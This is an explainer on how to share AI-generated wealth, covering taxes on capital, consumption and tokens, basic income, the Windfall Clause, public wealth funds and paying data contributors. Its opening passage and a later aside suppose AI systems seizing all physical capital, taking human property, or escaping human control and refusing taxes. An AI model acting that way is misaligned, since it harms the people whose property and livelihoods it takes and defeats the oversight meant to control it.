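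In one scenario from Growiec and colleagues, AI systems respect human property but own more and more of the hardware. The economy grows faster, but people get none of the extra growth. In a bleaker scenario, the AI systems ignore human property rights, seize all the physical capital and set people's incomes themselves, perhaps at zero.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argues that giving AI systems property rights would make such a seizure less likely, because AI systems that owned property would be reluctant to weaken property rights in general. Mowshowitz thinks they could agree to take human property while respecting one another's, as wealthy groups that lost their power have often had their property taken. Assadi's argument also covers only theft and violence. Even if he is right, AI systems could still end up with nearly everything by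 saving more than people do.

Trammell and Patel think it should be possible for voters to keep control of the state even once their work is no longer needed. If so, Mowshowitz sees little to fear from inequality itself, because a very small tax would let everyone live in great comfort. He wouldn't mind if somebody else owned the Andromeda galaxy. He says Patel would object to such fortunes even if everyone else had $10 million a year. Mowshowitz worries instead that the owners could turn their wealth into political power.

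## Taxing the gains and paying everyone

Whether a very small tax would be enough depends on its purpose. If output per person grew a hundredfold, a 1% tax on all income could pay everyone today's average income. Reducing inequality would take a much higher tax. If a government divides the revenue from a flat income tax equally among everyone, and nobody changes what they earn, the Gini coefficient for income falls by a percentage equal to the tax rate. Getting from the 0.95 that Trammell and Patel consider possible down to the 0.42 that Americans have now, before redistribution, would take a tax of about 56%.

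People in the second camp would leave companies, chips and robots with their private owners and share out part of the income. They disagree about what to tax, and some doubt that equal cash payments are the best use of the money.

### A payment to everyone

A universal basic income is expensive in an economy of ordinary size. Paying everyone a quarter of average income costs a quarter of national income, about what all American taxes raise now. Growiec and colleagues report that trials of basic income have generally found little effect on how much people work and some improvement in their well-being. No country has adopted one permanently. The trials can't show much about a country where hardly anyone works, because participants live among neighbours who have jobs.

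The payment alone reduces inequality as Growiec and colleagues measure it, which is by the variance of incomes after each is divided by the average, because the payment raises the average. They argue that it has no effect, since adding the same sum to every income leaves the gaps unchanged, but that is true only of gaps in dollars. Suppose one person has $20,000, another has $180,000, and a foreign donor gives each of them $50,000. The richer person goes from having nine times as much as the poorer one to just over three times as much, and the variance of their relative incomes drops from 0.64 to 0.28.

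Usually, though, the money comes from the same people who receive it. A 25% flat tax on this pair would fund a $25,000 payment to each and leave them with $40,000 and $160,000. If the government instead charged each of them $25,000, the charge would cancel the payment. So Growiec and colleagues are wrong that the payment is neutral by their measure, but right that its effect depends on who pays for it.

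Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, suspects that a large basic income would do too little for a society in which most people no longer work. He would rather use the money to subsidise work, including activities that earn little today but give people a sense of purpose. The paper he was discussing, *Public finance in the age of AI* by Korinek and Lockwood (2026), cites earlier research in which Korinek argues that subsidising work is worthwhile only if work has benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to work, such as friendships, a structured day or a more stable society. Nobody knows how large those benefits would be once most jobs had gone.

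### Who ends up paying

The company that pays a tax to the government may pass the cost on to others. If competing labs sell tokens at cost, a tax of $1 per million tokens will raise the price by $1, and customers will bear all of it. Economists call the final division of a tax's burden its *incidence*. The table gives the likely incidence of the main proposals.

| Tax or charge on | Who probably bears it | How to avoid it | Effect on growth |
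|---|---|---|---|
| Capital income | Owners, and workers if lower investment holds down wages | Move capital or profits to a low-tax country | Slows it, except where the tax falls on rent |
| Consumption | Everyone who spends, including people living on existing wealth | Buy off the books, make things at home, or never spend | Little direct effect on investment |
| Land | Whoever owns the land when the tax arrives | Claim that the value lies in the buildings | Almost none |
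| Energy | Electricity users and their customers | Put data centres abroad or use less power per calculation | Slows production that needs much power, though it may also cut pollution |
| Compute | Chip owners at first, then AI users | Build data centres abroad | Slows investment in AI |
| Tokens | Mostly customers if labs compete | Use a foreign model or run an open one privately | Little if businesses are exempt |
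| Permits to build compute and robots | Builders, and customers through higher prices | Build where the cap doesn't apply | Limits it directly |

The best tax for growth would fall only on rent, but rent is hard to recognise. A lab's enormous profit might come from a monopoly, or it might be the reward for a risky investment that failed for most of its rivals, and taxing that reward heavily would discourage similar investments. Land is the clearest case of rent but not a large one. Natural resources of all kinds earn about 5% of world income, so even a 100% tax on them would take only a fifth of the share of income that American taxes take now. AI itself is awkward to tax because, as *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, it is intangible and mobile, and companies build it into many other services.

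Governments could require companies to buy permits before building machines. Growiec and colleagues describe a 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, called *Plan A*, in which countries agree to cap the production of compute and robots and confine AI-run industry to special zones. Companies bid for permits to build, and the money funds a "Citizen's Dividend". If a robot costs $20,000 to build and the cap makes it worth $50,000, companies will bid up to $30,000 for a permit, so the public collects the value that the scarcity creates. Because the tax is paid before the robot is built, an owner can't avoid it by hiding the robot. But companies that already owned robots would gain from the scarcity without paying, unless the rules covered existing machines too. The plan also requires every country that can make advanced chips to join.

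### Consumption first, capital later

Korinek and Lockwood think governments should lean on different taxes at different stages. They begin with how much a government can raise from wages. If α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how sharply people cut back their work when taxes rise, the most that a flat tax on wages can raise, as a share of output, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

With ε at 0.5, the limit is 50% of output when capital gets a third of income, 18% when it gets 80%, and less than 5% when it gets 95%. The United States collects about 25% of output from all its taxes. Rapid growth could still make the smaller share worth more money than before, but a government that relied on taxing wages would fall further behind the owners of capital.

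At that stage, Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes. A 25% tax on purchases takes a fifth of what people spend, whether the money comes from wages or savings. It therefore works like a 20% tax on wages plus a one-off 20% tax on existing wealth. It takes the same share whether people spend their money this year or in thirty years, so it doesn't penalize saving.

A tax on capital income penalises saving. Someone who saves $1,000 at 5% interest has $4,322 after thirty years. If the government takes 30% of the interest every year, the saver ends up with $2,807, or 35% less. Over ten years the loss is only 13%. Because the loss grows with time, the tax discourages the long-term investment that makes an economy richer.

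Equal payments to everyone can make a consumption tax favor the poor, even though such taxes have a reputation for hitting the poor hardest because they spend a larger share of their income. At a rate of 20%, someone who buys $10,000 of goods pays $2,000 and someone who buys $100,000 pays $20,000. If each then receives $11,000, the first is $9,000 better off and the second $9,000 worse off.

Once nobody earns wages, Korinek and Lockwood's model favours the highest consumption tax that a government can enforce. At a rate of 900%, a $10 million fortune would buy $1 million of goods, and the other $9 million would go into payments to everyone. As the rate rises further, everyone's consumption becomes nearly equal. The model leaves out the effort that goes into choosing good investments, which such a tax would presumably discourage. In practice, people would also evade the tax or do more for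 themselves at home, which limits how high the rate can go. Once consumption taxes reached that limit, Korinek and Lockwood would add a tax on capital income.

A consumption tax also raises nothing from a fortune that its owner never spends. This becomes the main problem in Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, when AI systems use most of what the economy produces for purposes other than human consumption. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax capital directly. Setting the rate is like deciding how many trees to cut in a forest each year, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest version, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4%. The tax applies to roughly the whole stock of capital, not just the income from it. If the stock would otherwise grow by 20% a year, the tax takes about a quarter of the growth. Under another common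 assumption about how people value future consumption, the best rate is about 11%.

Weinzierl wonders why AI systems that had escaped human control would agree to pay taxes. But Korinek and Lockwood note that the same problem arises if a few people own the AI industry, consume all they want, and reinvest the rest. Trammell and Patel expect something similar, in which the most determined savers come to own most of the wealth. Capital taxes might therefore be necessary even while people were still firmly in charge. Weinzierl is comfortable with that, since most countries already tax capital and he thinks such taxes help people accept the economic system as legitimate, a benefit missing from standard tax models.

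During the first stage, Korinek and Lockwood would tax a household's AI subscription but not the AI that a factory uses, because taxing tools makes production less efficient. Governments would therefore have to tell final buyers apart from businesses. Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, but Anthropic had no input into the paper.

### Why token taxes rank last

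Several proposals in 2026 would tax AI use directly. According to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, the entrepreneur Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge per token, Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo proposed a 10% surcharge on token bills, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei floated a 3% levy on revenue from AI use. These taxes would not raise much yet. A 10% tax on Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would raise about $1.7 billion. If revenue stayed at that level for a year, the tax would give each American about $20.

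Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, make the fullest case for a token tax. They would add a percentage to the customer's bill and exempt businesses that use AI to produce something else. They would also have cloud companies check how many tokens a lab used, because customers usually see only the finished answer and the lab can misreport the number. But Google and Amazon sell cloud computing and also own part of Anthropic, so they would have a conflict of interest. Irwin and colleagues also treat AI that people run on their own machines as an unsolved problem, because there is no sale to tax.

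Dave Friedman, whose objections to Cuban's plan appear in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, adds that labs decide what counts as a token and could make tokens bigger. Token prices have also been falling about two-hundredfold a year. A fixed charge would soon exceed the price, or shrink to almost nothing if the government lowered it in step with prices. Taxing a percentage of the bill avoids both problems. But the business exemption would still leave an insurance policy or a film untaxed, even if AI did nearly all the work behind it. An ordinary value-added tax would cover both.

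Growiec and colleagues compare how policies affect inequality in the long run, assuming that each tax pays for a basic income. In their comparison, taxes on capital or compute and permits to build compute and robots reduce income inequality most reliably. Taxes on energy, land and consumption have weaker or less certain effects, and the assessments of land and energy taxes are partly guesswork because the model includes neither land nor energy. Token taxes have no effect. Only universal basic capital, which gives people assets instead of cash, also makes ownership more equal.

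Token taxes do badly in the model because software's share of income eventually shrinks to almost nothing. But Growiec and colleagues accept that taxing AI might at first reduce inequality more than taxing capital, because so few people own AI companies. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), the same three economists find that a tax on AI becomes worthwhile when office workers start to consider switching to manual jobs.

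Even the long-run result depends on competition. Suppose AI supplies all the instructions at no cost, and their formula for hardware and instructions has θ at −1 and weights of one third and two thirds. If competing labs provide 100 units of software for each unit of hardware, output is 2.94 and software earns 2% of it. A single lab controlling all the software would earn more by releasing only two units. Output would fall to 1.5, and the lab would take half. As hardware grew, the lab could release proportionally more software and keep taking half indefinitely.

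So the result doesn't hold under a lasting monopoly. A percentage tax on the lab's sales could then raise a lot of revenue. In this example it would not raise prices, because software costs nothing to copy and so the tax doesn't change the most profitable amount to release. A fixed charge per token would make the lab release even less. Neither tax would recover the output lost to the monopoly, which is almost half of what competing labs would make possible.

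In Jackson and Kanik's model (*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, 2026), any tax below 100% on a monopolist's profits leaves its output unchanged, but workers do better still if the government restores competition. Early on, the profits are too small to compensate the workers whom AI displaces. In one simulation they become large enough only when AI is about six times as productive as it was when firms first adopted it. Until then, the government also has to tax the people whose wages AI has raised, such as the engineers who build it.

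### The Windfall Clause

Before it earns large profits, a company could also promise to share them. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a binding contract under which an AI company donates a rising share of its profits once they reach a historic size. The schedule below is illustrative, and its last column shows what a company would pay if its yearly profit were 2% of world output.

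| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Share donated | Payment, as a share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| First 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.009% |
| From 1% to 10% | 20% | 0.200% |
| Above 10% | 50% | 0% |
| **Total** | | **0.209%** |

The company would give away about 10% of its profit. Split equally among everyone in the world, that would be roughly $30 a year each at today's incomes.

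O'Keefe and colleagues argue that signing would earn companies goodwill, help them recruit, and reduce the risk that governments would seize their assets. They also think directors of American companies could legally agree to it, partly because profits large enough to trigger payment are so unlikely that the promise costs shareholders little. But that also means the promise would probably do little for anyone else. Payments would start when a company's annual profits passed 0.1% of world output, which is well over $100 billion. Anthropic's total revenue was running at about $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026.

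In *Predistribution over Redistribution*, a paper from the research group Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), Saffron Huang and Sam Manning object that the clause takes effect only after wealth has become extremely concentrated. By then, they argue, the company might be powerful enough to ignore its promise. They also doubt that governments would let wealth become that concentrated. The Bell System's revenue, not its profit, peaked at about 0.4% of world output in the 1970s, and the American government later broke it up. Huang and Manning understate what the clause would raise. They calculate that a company with profits equal to 10% of world output would donate about 1.81% of those profits, but under the schedule it would donate 1.81% of world output, or 18% of its profits.

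The schedule also applies to each company separately. Twenty companies that each earned 0.1% of world output would together make as much as the company in the table but owe nothing. Labs, cloud companies and chip makers all take a share of AI revenue, so a split like this seems at least as likely as one giant winner. The clause also leaves out rising share prices, which have so far given investors in AI far more than profits have.

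### Paying people in other countries

If only one country taxes capital heavily, it risks driving that capital away. Rich people don't seem especially quick to leave. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* cites research in which each percentage point of wealth tax reduced the number of very wealthy residents by about 2%. Profits move more easily, since a company can assign its software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country without moving any employees. Growiec and colleagues therefore think a basic income funded by capital taxes would probably need international agreement.

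Countries that import AI have less to tax. In the simulation, the foreign owner's rent is about an eighth of the country's output and leaves as a licence fee. Taxes on company profits, robots, compute and tokens mostly miss this rent, but a levy on AI sales inside the country, or on the fee as it crosses the border, reaches it. Irwin and colleagues think a token tax would reach it too. The disagreement may be mostly about design, because they would charge the tax where customers use the AI, much like a levy on local sales. A supplier with market power might still raise its prices, so that local customers pay part of the tax.

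The poorest countries buy so little AI that even a well-designed levy would raise little there. Yelizarova's *The Missing Institution* proposes a global fund that would pay individuals a regular dividend, starting with the poorest communities and expanding as money came in. Small sums could matter a great deal to people in these communities. If the money in the Windfall Clause example, which came to $30 per person, went only to the poorest tenth of humanity, each of them would get about $300 a year. Someone living on $2 a day has $730 a year.

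Yelizarova doesn't think the clause as it stands could pay for this, because companies can shift, hide or reinvest profits to stay below a threshold. She suggests the fund could hold shares in AI companies, receive part of what governments raise from taxing AI, or collect contributions from firms that replace much of their workforce. Labs would make those contributions a condition of using their best models. Each option needs cooperation from companies or governments that would rather keep the money.

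She points to two existing dividends. Alaska usually pays each resident between $1,000 and $2,000 a year from its oil revenues, but the state can cut the payment when its budget is tight. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenues, and tribal law protects the payments. In both places, the recipients elect the government that controls the source of the money, whereas most recipients of a global dividend would have no vote in the countries where the AI companies are based.

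## Giving the public a share of ownership

Anyone who lives on a government payment depends on later governments to keep paying it. Pensioners already do, but they live among workers whose labour and taxes the state needs. People in the third camp worry about a state that needs neither, and they would rather give the public a share of the capital itself. They could do this through universal basic capital, in which each person would own assets such as shares. They could also use a *public wealth fund* (also called a sovereign wealth fund), which would hold the assets for everyone and might pay out the returns as a dividend.

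### Why a share might be safer than cash

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank schemes by how much control over capital they give people. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here includes robots.) Charity gives the least. A basic income gives slightly more, because citizens can vote for the people who tax and regulate the owners. A public wealth fund adds a shareholder's vote, which the state casts. Under universal basic capital, citizens cast that vote themselves. For the most control, Trammell and Ho imagine giving each citizen some machines and a *kill switch* to shut them down.

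Shares also remain valuable to the public if a company moves abroad. Suppose an AI company moves its headquarters and data centres from California to Singapore. The United States might lose most of the tax that funded its basic income, but an American fund that owned 1% of the company would still receive 1% of any dividends.

The kill switch is meant to replace workers' power to strike, since people without jobs could still switch off their machines. After the Industrial Revolution, factories needed large numbers of literate people living close together, and those people could strike if they had no political say. Trammell and Ho suggest that democracy and the welfare state may have flourished partly for that reason. They admit that the idea of a kill switch might sound cartoonish and that building such switches into critical infrastructure would be very risky.

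They also give a reason to think cash payments are less fragile than this suggests. Nearly every rich country makes large payments to people whose labour earns little, especially the elderly, and nothing forces those payments to stop once everyone's labour earns little. But voters set up today's pensions while most of them had jobs and expected to retire, so pensions are weak evidence of how the owners of robots would treat people whose labour they had never needed.

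A government that could stop paying a basic income could also seize people's shares or tax their dividends at 100%. Shares are still safer than a basic income, mainly because a government can cut a payment with one budget vote, while seizing shares would alarm everyone else who owned property. Shares give people control only if they carry enough votes, which Anthropic's publicly sold shares don't.

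People could also buy their own shares with a basic income. Trammell and Ho reply that people used to living on wages might save too little, and that a large fund could invest in private companies that don't accept small investors. Widespread ownership might even protect people who own nothing, by making it harder for a few rich owners to dominate politics.

### Whether everyone helped to make AI

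These are reasons to give people some kind of capital. The usual argument for giving them part of the AI companies is that everybody helped to make AI. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, calls AI a "public resource" that gets its value from humanity's books, songs, computer code, conversations and ideas. The bill's findings add that the public should share in any wealth a public resource generates.

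But every industry draws on what earlier generations worked out. A drug company relies on two centuries of published chemistry, and few people conclude that the public should own half the company. Sanders's supporters can answer that AI companies copied people's actual work in bulk, and that their models now compete with the people who made it. That difference is real, but it supports paying those people, as the fourth camp wants, more than it supports giving a share to people who never wrote anything. RadicalxChange, a group that designs new forms of ownership, separates the public's claim from the creators' claim in *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026). It argues that the general public has a claim partly because society bears AI's risks without sharing the gains.

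Sanders compares AI to oil, which has paid for many public funds. A Hoover Institution essay objects that AI is not a natural resource and that its value depends on private firms continuing to innovate. Oil was in the ground before anyone drilled for it. It also differs from training data in that a barrel sold by one company can't be sold by another, whereas a library's books remain available after a model is trained on them.

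A supporter could accept these objections and still hold that the public deserves some share of every industry's profits, which is roughly what a tax on company profits takes. But that argument would no longer single out AI, and it gives no basis for choosing between a 5% and a 50% share, or for keeping the money in one country. According to the bill's findings, AI's wealth "must benefit humanity", but the bill would pay only people in the United States.

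### The proposals of 2026

An April policy paper proposed a public wealth fund. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which accompanied it, called the paper's ideas "early and exploratory". According to the main passage, quoted in Moneywise, the fund could invest in a diversified mix of AI companies and firms that use AI, and governments and AI companies would work out together how to pay for it.

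In July, the *Financial Times* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested to the Trump administration that each leading American AI company give 5% of its shares to a government fund. The fund might pay dividends, as Alaska's does. NBC Palm Springs noted in *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) that it was unclear whether OpenAI's rivals agreed.

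Sanders's bill says Anthropic "proposed" a sovereign wealth fund, which overstates what the company did. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025) listed such funds among ideas worth studying for a future with dramatic job losses, and added that the ideas weren't necessarily the company's own positions. Anthropic (2026) recommends investment accounts instead in its June economic policy framework. The federal government has begun to open these accounts for newborns, and Anthropic would extend them to all working-age adults and allow shares in AI companies to fund them. Anthropic would start soon because the accounts take years to grow. It still considers a sovereign fund only as one option for a time of extreme unemployment.

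| Proposal | Size of stake | Who pays | Who votes the shares | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's list of ideas, October 2025 | Left open | The state, by investing | The state | Left open |
| OpenAI's fund, April 2026 | Left open | Left open | Left open | Returns go to citizens |
| Sanders's bill, June 2026 | 50% | Existing shareholders | A public commission | 5% of the fund's value a year, if Congress approves |
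| Anthropic's accounts, June 2026 | Left open | The state, perhaps with help from AI companies | Left open | People draw on their own accounts |
| Altman's reported plan, July 2026 | 5% | Existing shareholders | Left open | Perhaps a yearly dividend |

Companies would pay Sanders's levy in new shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the fund, so an investor who had owned 10% would then own 5%. The levy would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from large AI models, AI data centres, AI chips or advanced robots. A company with other businesses, such as Google, would have to split off its AI business within 90 days. The fund would receive half of each class of share, including any with extra votes. With half the votes, its managers could block any decision that needed a majority but would need another shareholder's support to pass one.

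### What each American would receive

The bill authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average market value each year, minus the fund's running costs. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office estimates the fund's value from current share prices. The table applies the payout rule to that estimate and then to a 5% stake, assuming 340 million Americans and ignoring running costs. The last row uses investors' March 2026 valuation of OpenAI, $852 billion.

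| Public stake | Value | Yearly payout | Per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the companies in Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $350 billion | about $1,030 |
| 5% of the same companies | $700 billion | $35 billion | about $103 |
| 5% of OpenAI alone | $42.6 billion | $2.1 billion | about $6 |

The middle row probably makes Altman's plan look more generous than it is, because the plan would cover only leading AI companies. Sanders's estimate values a half share of its companies at $7 trillion, so all of them are worth $14 trillion, and OpenAI accounts for only 6% of that. Chip makers and cloud companies must account for much of the rest.

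Altman used to favour a larger transfer. Diamant (2026), in *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows*, describes his 2021 plan for an "American Equity Fund", under which large companies would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year. If the public had kept all those shares, it would have owned more than 5% of each company in the third year and about 22% after ten years.

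Sanders's $1,030 isn't guaranteed. Congress would have to approve the money, and could spend some of it on health care, education or housing instead. The fund would also need enough cash. The bill doesn't require it to sell shares to make payments, so most of the money would have to come from company dividends, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is likely to pay soon. If Anthropic were worth $1 trillion, a yearly payout of 5% of the public's half would be $25 billion. Anthropic's adjusted profit in the third quarter of 2026 was about $2.5 billion. Even if the company earned that much every quarter and paid it all out, the fund would receive only $5 billion a year. The fund could sell shares to make up the difference, but selling 5% of its holding every year would reduce its stake from 50% to 30% within ten years.

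Even the full payment of $350 billion would replace only about 3% of American workers' pay, which totaled almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to the British magazine Prospect. To pay every American $20,000 a year under the same rule, the fund would have to be worth about $136 trillion.

### Norway, Alaska and Russia

Norway has been building its fund since 1990. Prospect puts it at well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen. Sanders's fund would start with about $20,600 per American. Norway shows that a democracy can save a windfall for decades without spending it all. But Norway filled its fund with oil revenue and spread the money across thousands of companies around the world. The fund owns slightly more than 2% of all European shares. Sanders's fund would own half of every large company in one industry, all of them American, so Norway is a better precedent for OpenAI's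 diversified fund than for his.

Norway also spends its fund's returns on public services instead of paying a dividend, as Alaska does. According to the Senate bill, Alaska's dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023 and $1,000 in 2025. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, gives $1,200 for 2026 and values the fund at $91 billion, or about $120,000 per resident. The 2026 dividend is therefore about 1% of each resident's share. Alaska's dividend competes with the state's other spending, and an American fund's dividend could too.

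In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. RadicalxChange says that well-connected buyers quickly bought people's shares for very little, and that corrupt auctions then helped create the oligarchs. It concludes that a collective body should hold the public's stake and that the stake should be hard to sell.

The Russian case doesn't entirely support that conclusion. People sold because they needed money and had no idea what the shares might be worth. Trammell and Ho point out that universal basic capital could forbid or delay sales. Some of the largest fortunes also came from auctions in 1995 of shares that the state still held. Collective ownership didn't protect those shares from officials willing to let them go cheaply.

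### Investment

The Hoover essay warns that targeting AI companies could discourage investors and founders or send them abroad. A single levy on existing shares would do limited damage if investors believed it wouldn't happen again. Sanders's office calls his levy a one-time tax, but the bill would also make companies issue the fund a matching number of shares every time they issue more.

Suppose a company worth $100 billion, half of it owned by the fund, sells new shares to raise $10 billion for data centres. The company is now worth $110 billion, and the fund still owns half. The fund has gained $5 billion without investing anything. New investors won't pay $10 billion for shares worth less than that, so the loss falls on the earlier private shareholders, whose shares drop in value from $50 billion to $45 billion. AI companies would therefore have a strong reason to borrow instead of selling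 shares, and the added debt would make them more likely to go bankrupt.

Start-ups would lose half of their shares to the fund soon after passing $200 million in revenue, so early investors would need to expect about twice the payoff from a success. The bill would still treat many companies that moved abroad on paper as American, but it wouldn't prevent founders from starting a new lab in another country.

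### Concentrated risk

Sanders says Americans can't lose money on shares they get for nothing, but people who came to rely on the dividend would lose income if AI companies did badly. The companies are also closely linked financially. Prospect describes how the chip maker Nvidia invests in OpenAI, which then spends the money on Nvidia's chips, so trouble at one company could quickly spread to others.

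AI shares could still be good insurance for workers if their value rose as machines took people's jobs. But their value might not rise if competition forced AI companies to pass most of the gains on to customers. The gains could also go to the owners of hardware, as Growiec and colleagues expect in the long run. Sanders's fund would own chip makers and data centres as well as labs, whereas a 5% stake in the leading labs might miss most of those gains. A fund that invested in the whole economy, as OpenAI suggested, would be even safer, though it would make less if a few AI companies ended up with nearly everything.

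### The state as owner and regulator

A government that owned AI shares could lose money by regulating AI strictly. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, fears that such a government would try to keep the companies from ever failing. Prospect suspects that Altman may see 5% as a bargain price for protection from regulation, and compares the danger to Norway's continued licensing of oil and gas projects in the Arctic. Participants in a RadicalxChange discussion worried that the public might stop objecting to how companies used AI once it was paid. Governments that tax company profits already have some of this conflict of interest, but owning half of a company would make it much stronger.

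Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down. His bill would create a seven-member commission to vote the fund's shares and choose as many company directors as those shares allow. Those directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even where that hurt the company's profits. A vote to delay a dangerous model might therefore reduce everyone's payment. The bill also bars the fund from rescuing a failing AI company, though Congress could still rescue one with other money.

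The president would choose the commissioners from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, who often belong to the same party. No more than four of the seven could come from one party, and the president could dismiss them only for misconduct or failing to do the job. But Congress could change any of these rules. Hoover's essay describes how the 1935 Social Security Act planned a large reserve for future pensions, and how Congress had largely abandoned that plan within four years. A public fund may therefore be no safer than a promise of cash unless it is hard for later governments to alter. Canada's pension fund is better protected because changing its governing law takes broad agreement between the federal government and the provinces.

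### Partial common ownership

RadicalxChange also considers a design in which the owner of an asset names its price, pays a regular fee based on that price, and must sell to anyone who offers that price. Suppose a lab's best model is worth $100 billion to the lab and the yearly fee is 5%. If the lab declares that value, it pays $5 billion a year. It could declare $40 billion and pay $2 billion a year, but a rival could then buy the model for $40 billion.

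This system, called *partial common ownership*, raises money for the public without requiring officials to work out what a model is worth, and it moves assets to people who can use them better. But the fee has to be set carefully. Each dollar added to the declared price costs the lab five cents a year, and the lab gets that dollar only if somebody buys. If the chance of a purchase is well below 5% a year, the lab saves money by declaring too low a price.

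Taiwan used a version of this for land from 1954 to 1977, with the state as the only possible buyer. RadicalxChange thinks that could work for AI too, if the government had the money to buy and followed clear rules. A public trust could own the model permanently, while companies that met safety standards competed for the licence to run it.

Its main weakness, which RadicalxChange acknowledges, is that the highest bidder for an AI model is whoever can make the most money from it. Profit is often a reasonable guide to the best use of land, but the most profitable use of an AI model might be one that the public wants to prevent, such as manipulating customers. Regulators could limit what a licence allowed, but they would then have to decide which uses were acceptable, which is the hardest part. A forced sale would also transfer less than a sale of land does, because the lab could keep the staff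 and knowledge needed to build a better model.

### Public support and political prospects

Diamant reports that in a June 2026 survey by the research firm Verasight, nearly seven in ten Americans supported moving half of AI companies' stock into a public fund. When the question mentioned that Sanders backed it, support was still 64%. Sanders introduced his bill that month, so many respondents had probably heard few arguments against it.

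Byrne (2026), in *A Piece of the Machine*, cites a British poll from May in which 65% of respondents expected AI's economic benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and only 7% expected society to share them fairly. Byrne, a member of parliament, proposes a National AI Dividend Fund that would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure or data helped to create them. For example, a company might give up some shares in return for a faster connection to the electricity grid. Such a trade is easier to defend than a levy because the company gets something specific.

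By early December 2026, none of the American proposals had become law. Sanders's bill had no cosponsors when he introduced it, and Munis (2026), in *Make AI work for ordinary people*, thought it unlikely to pass. Altman told Sanders that the public should own part of the AI companies but that he couldn't support a 50% share. Altman's own 5% plan would probably need an act of Congress too. By June, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses to its April paper and was choosing researchers to fund.

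President Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, though Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) described Anthropic as not taking part. Munis cites reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund for the shares, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into children's investment accounts. Schena counted 30 government investments in other companies, worth $27 billion, between January 2025 and July 2026. The income from these investments goes back to the government, and no rule reserves any of it for people who lose work to AI.

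Some Americans may benefit sooner through their pensions. Before Anthropic sold shares to the public, Hornstein reported in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some of the largest public pension plans stood to profit from the sale.

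## Paying the people whose work trains the models

A pension fund that buys shares in Anthropic gets part of the profits because it put in money. The fourth camp thinks people who put in data should earn something too.

### Data as labour

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who helped develop virtual reality, argued in his 2013 book *Who Owns the Future?* that companies should keep track of whose work they use and pay for it. One of his examples was automatic translation. The software relied on matching new sentences to ones that people had already translated, although it seemed to work by itself. Those translators got nothing for this use of their work.

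In 2018 Jaron Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl argued for treating data as labour. Companies usually treat it as something people leave behind when they use a free service, so whoever collects it keeps it. Lanier and Weyl thought pay would encourage people to supply better data, and people would feel less useless if they got credit for what AI could do. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute defines data labour as any activity that produces digital records useful for generating capital, which includes clicking on search results as well as writing Reddit posts.

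### Anthropic's 2021 memo

In the summer of 2021, a few months after Anthropic was founded, a memo called "An Economic Model for Compensating Data Producers" circulated among its leaders. It later became public as an exhibit in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit brought by authors, and RadicalxChange, which Weyl founded, has published extracts. The memo warned that large companies were training AI on "distributed human labor", keeping the profits and "in the long run making the human labor obsolete". It predicted that if nothing changed, AI companies would grow more unpopular but go on taking data, angry creators would try to restrict access to their work, and governments would crack down, probably on AI in general.

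The memo proposes treating a trained model somewhat like a company. People whose data trained it would hold equity in proportion to their contribution and receive a fraction of the profits. The memo calls this "a sort of 'guaranteed basic capital' for the machine age". AI companies would grant the equity voluntarily at first. Granting it would then become a norm, and eventually contributors would have a legal right to it.

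Suppose a model earned $1 billion in profit and its contributors held a 10% share in the model. A contributor who supplied a thousandth of the data's value would get $100,000, and one who supplied a ten-millionth would get $10. But labs replace their models quickly, and a share in a retired model earns nothing. Contributors would probably also need a stake in its successors or in the company itself.

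Margin notes show that Dario Amodei, his co-founder Chris Olah and the researcher Andy Jones took the idea seriously. Jones compared it to farming and forestry, where many small suppliers provide something essential and no single buyer can take all the value. Amodei thought the industry might reach such an arrangement eventually, "but not without a bunch of hatred, threats, and mutual acrimony". He hoped to avoid that by proposing the final arrangement at the start. RadicalxChange's *Anthropic's Unsealed Memo Validates Data Dignity* also quotes his worry that "collective action problems or blunt government action" might prevent it.

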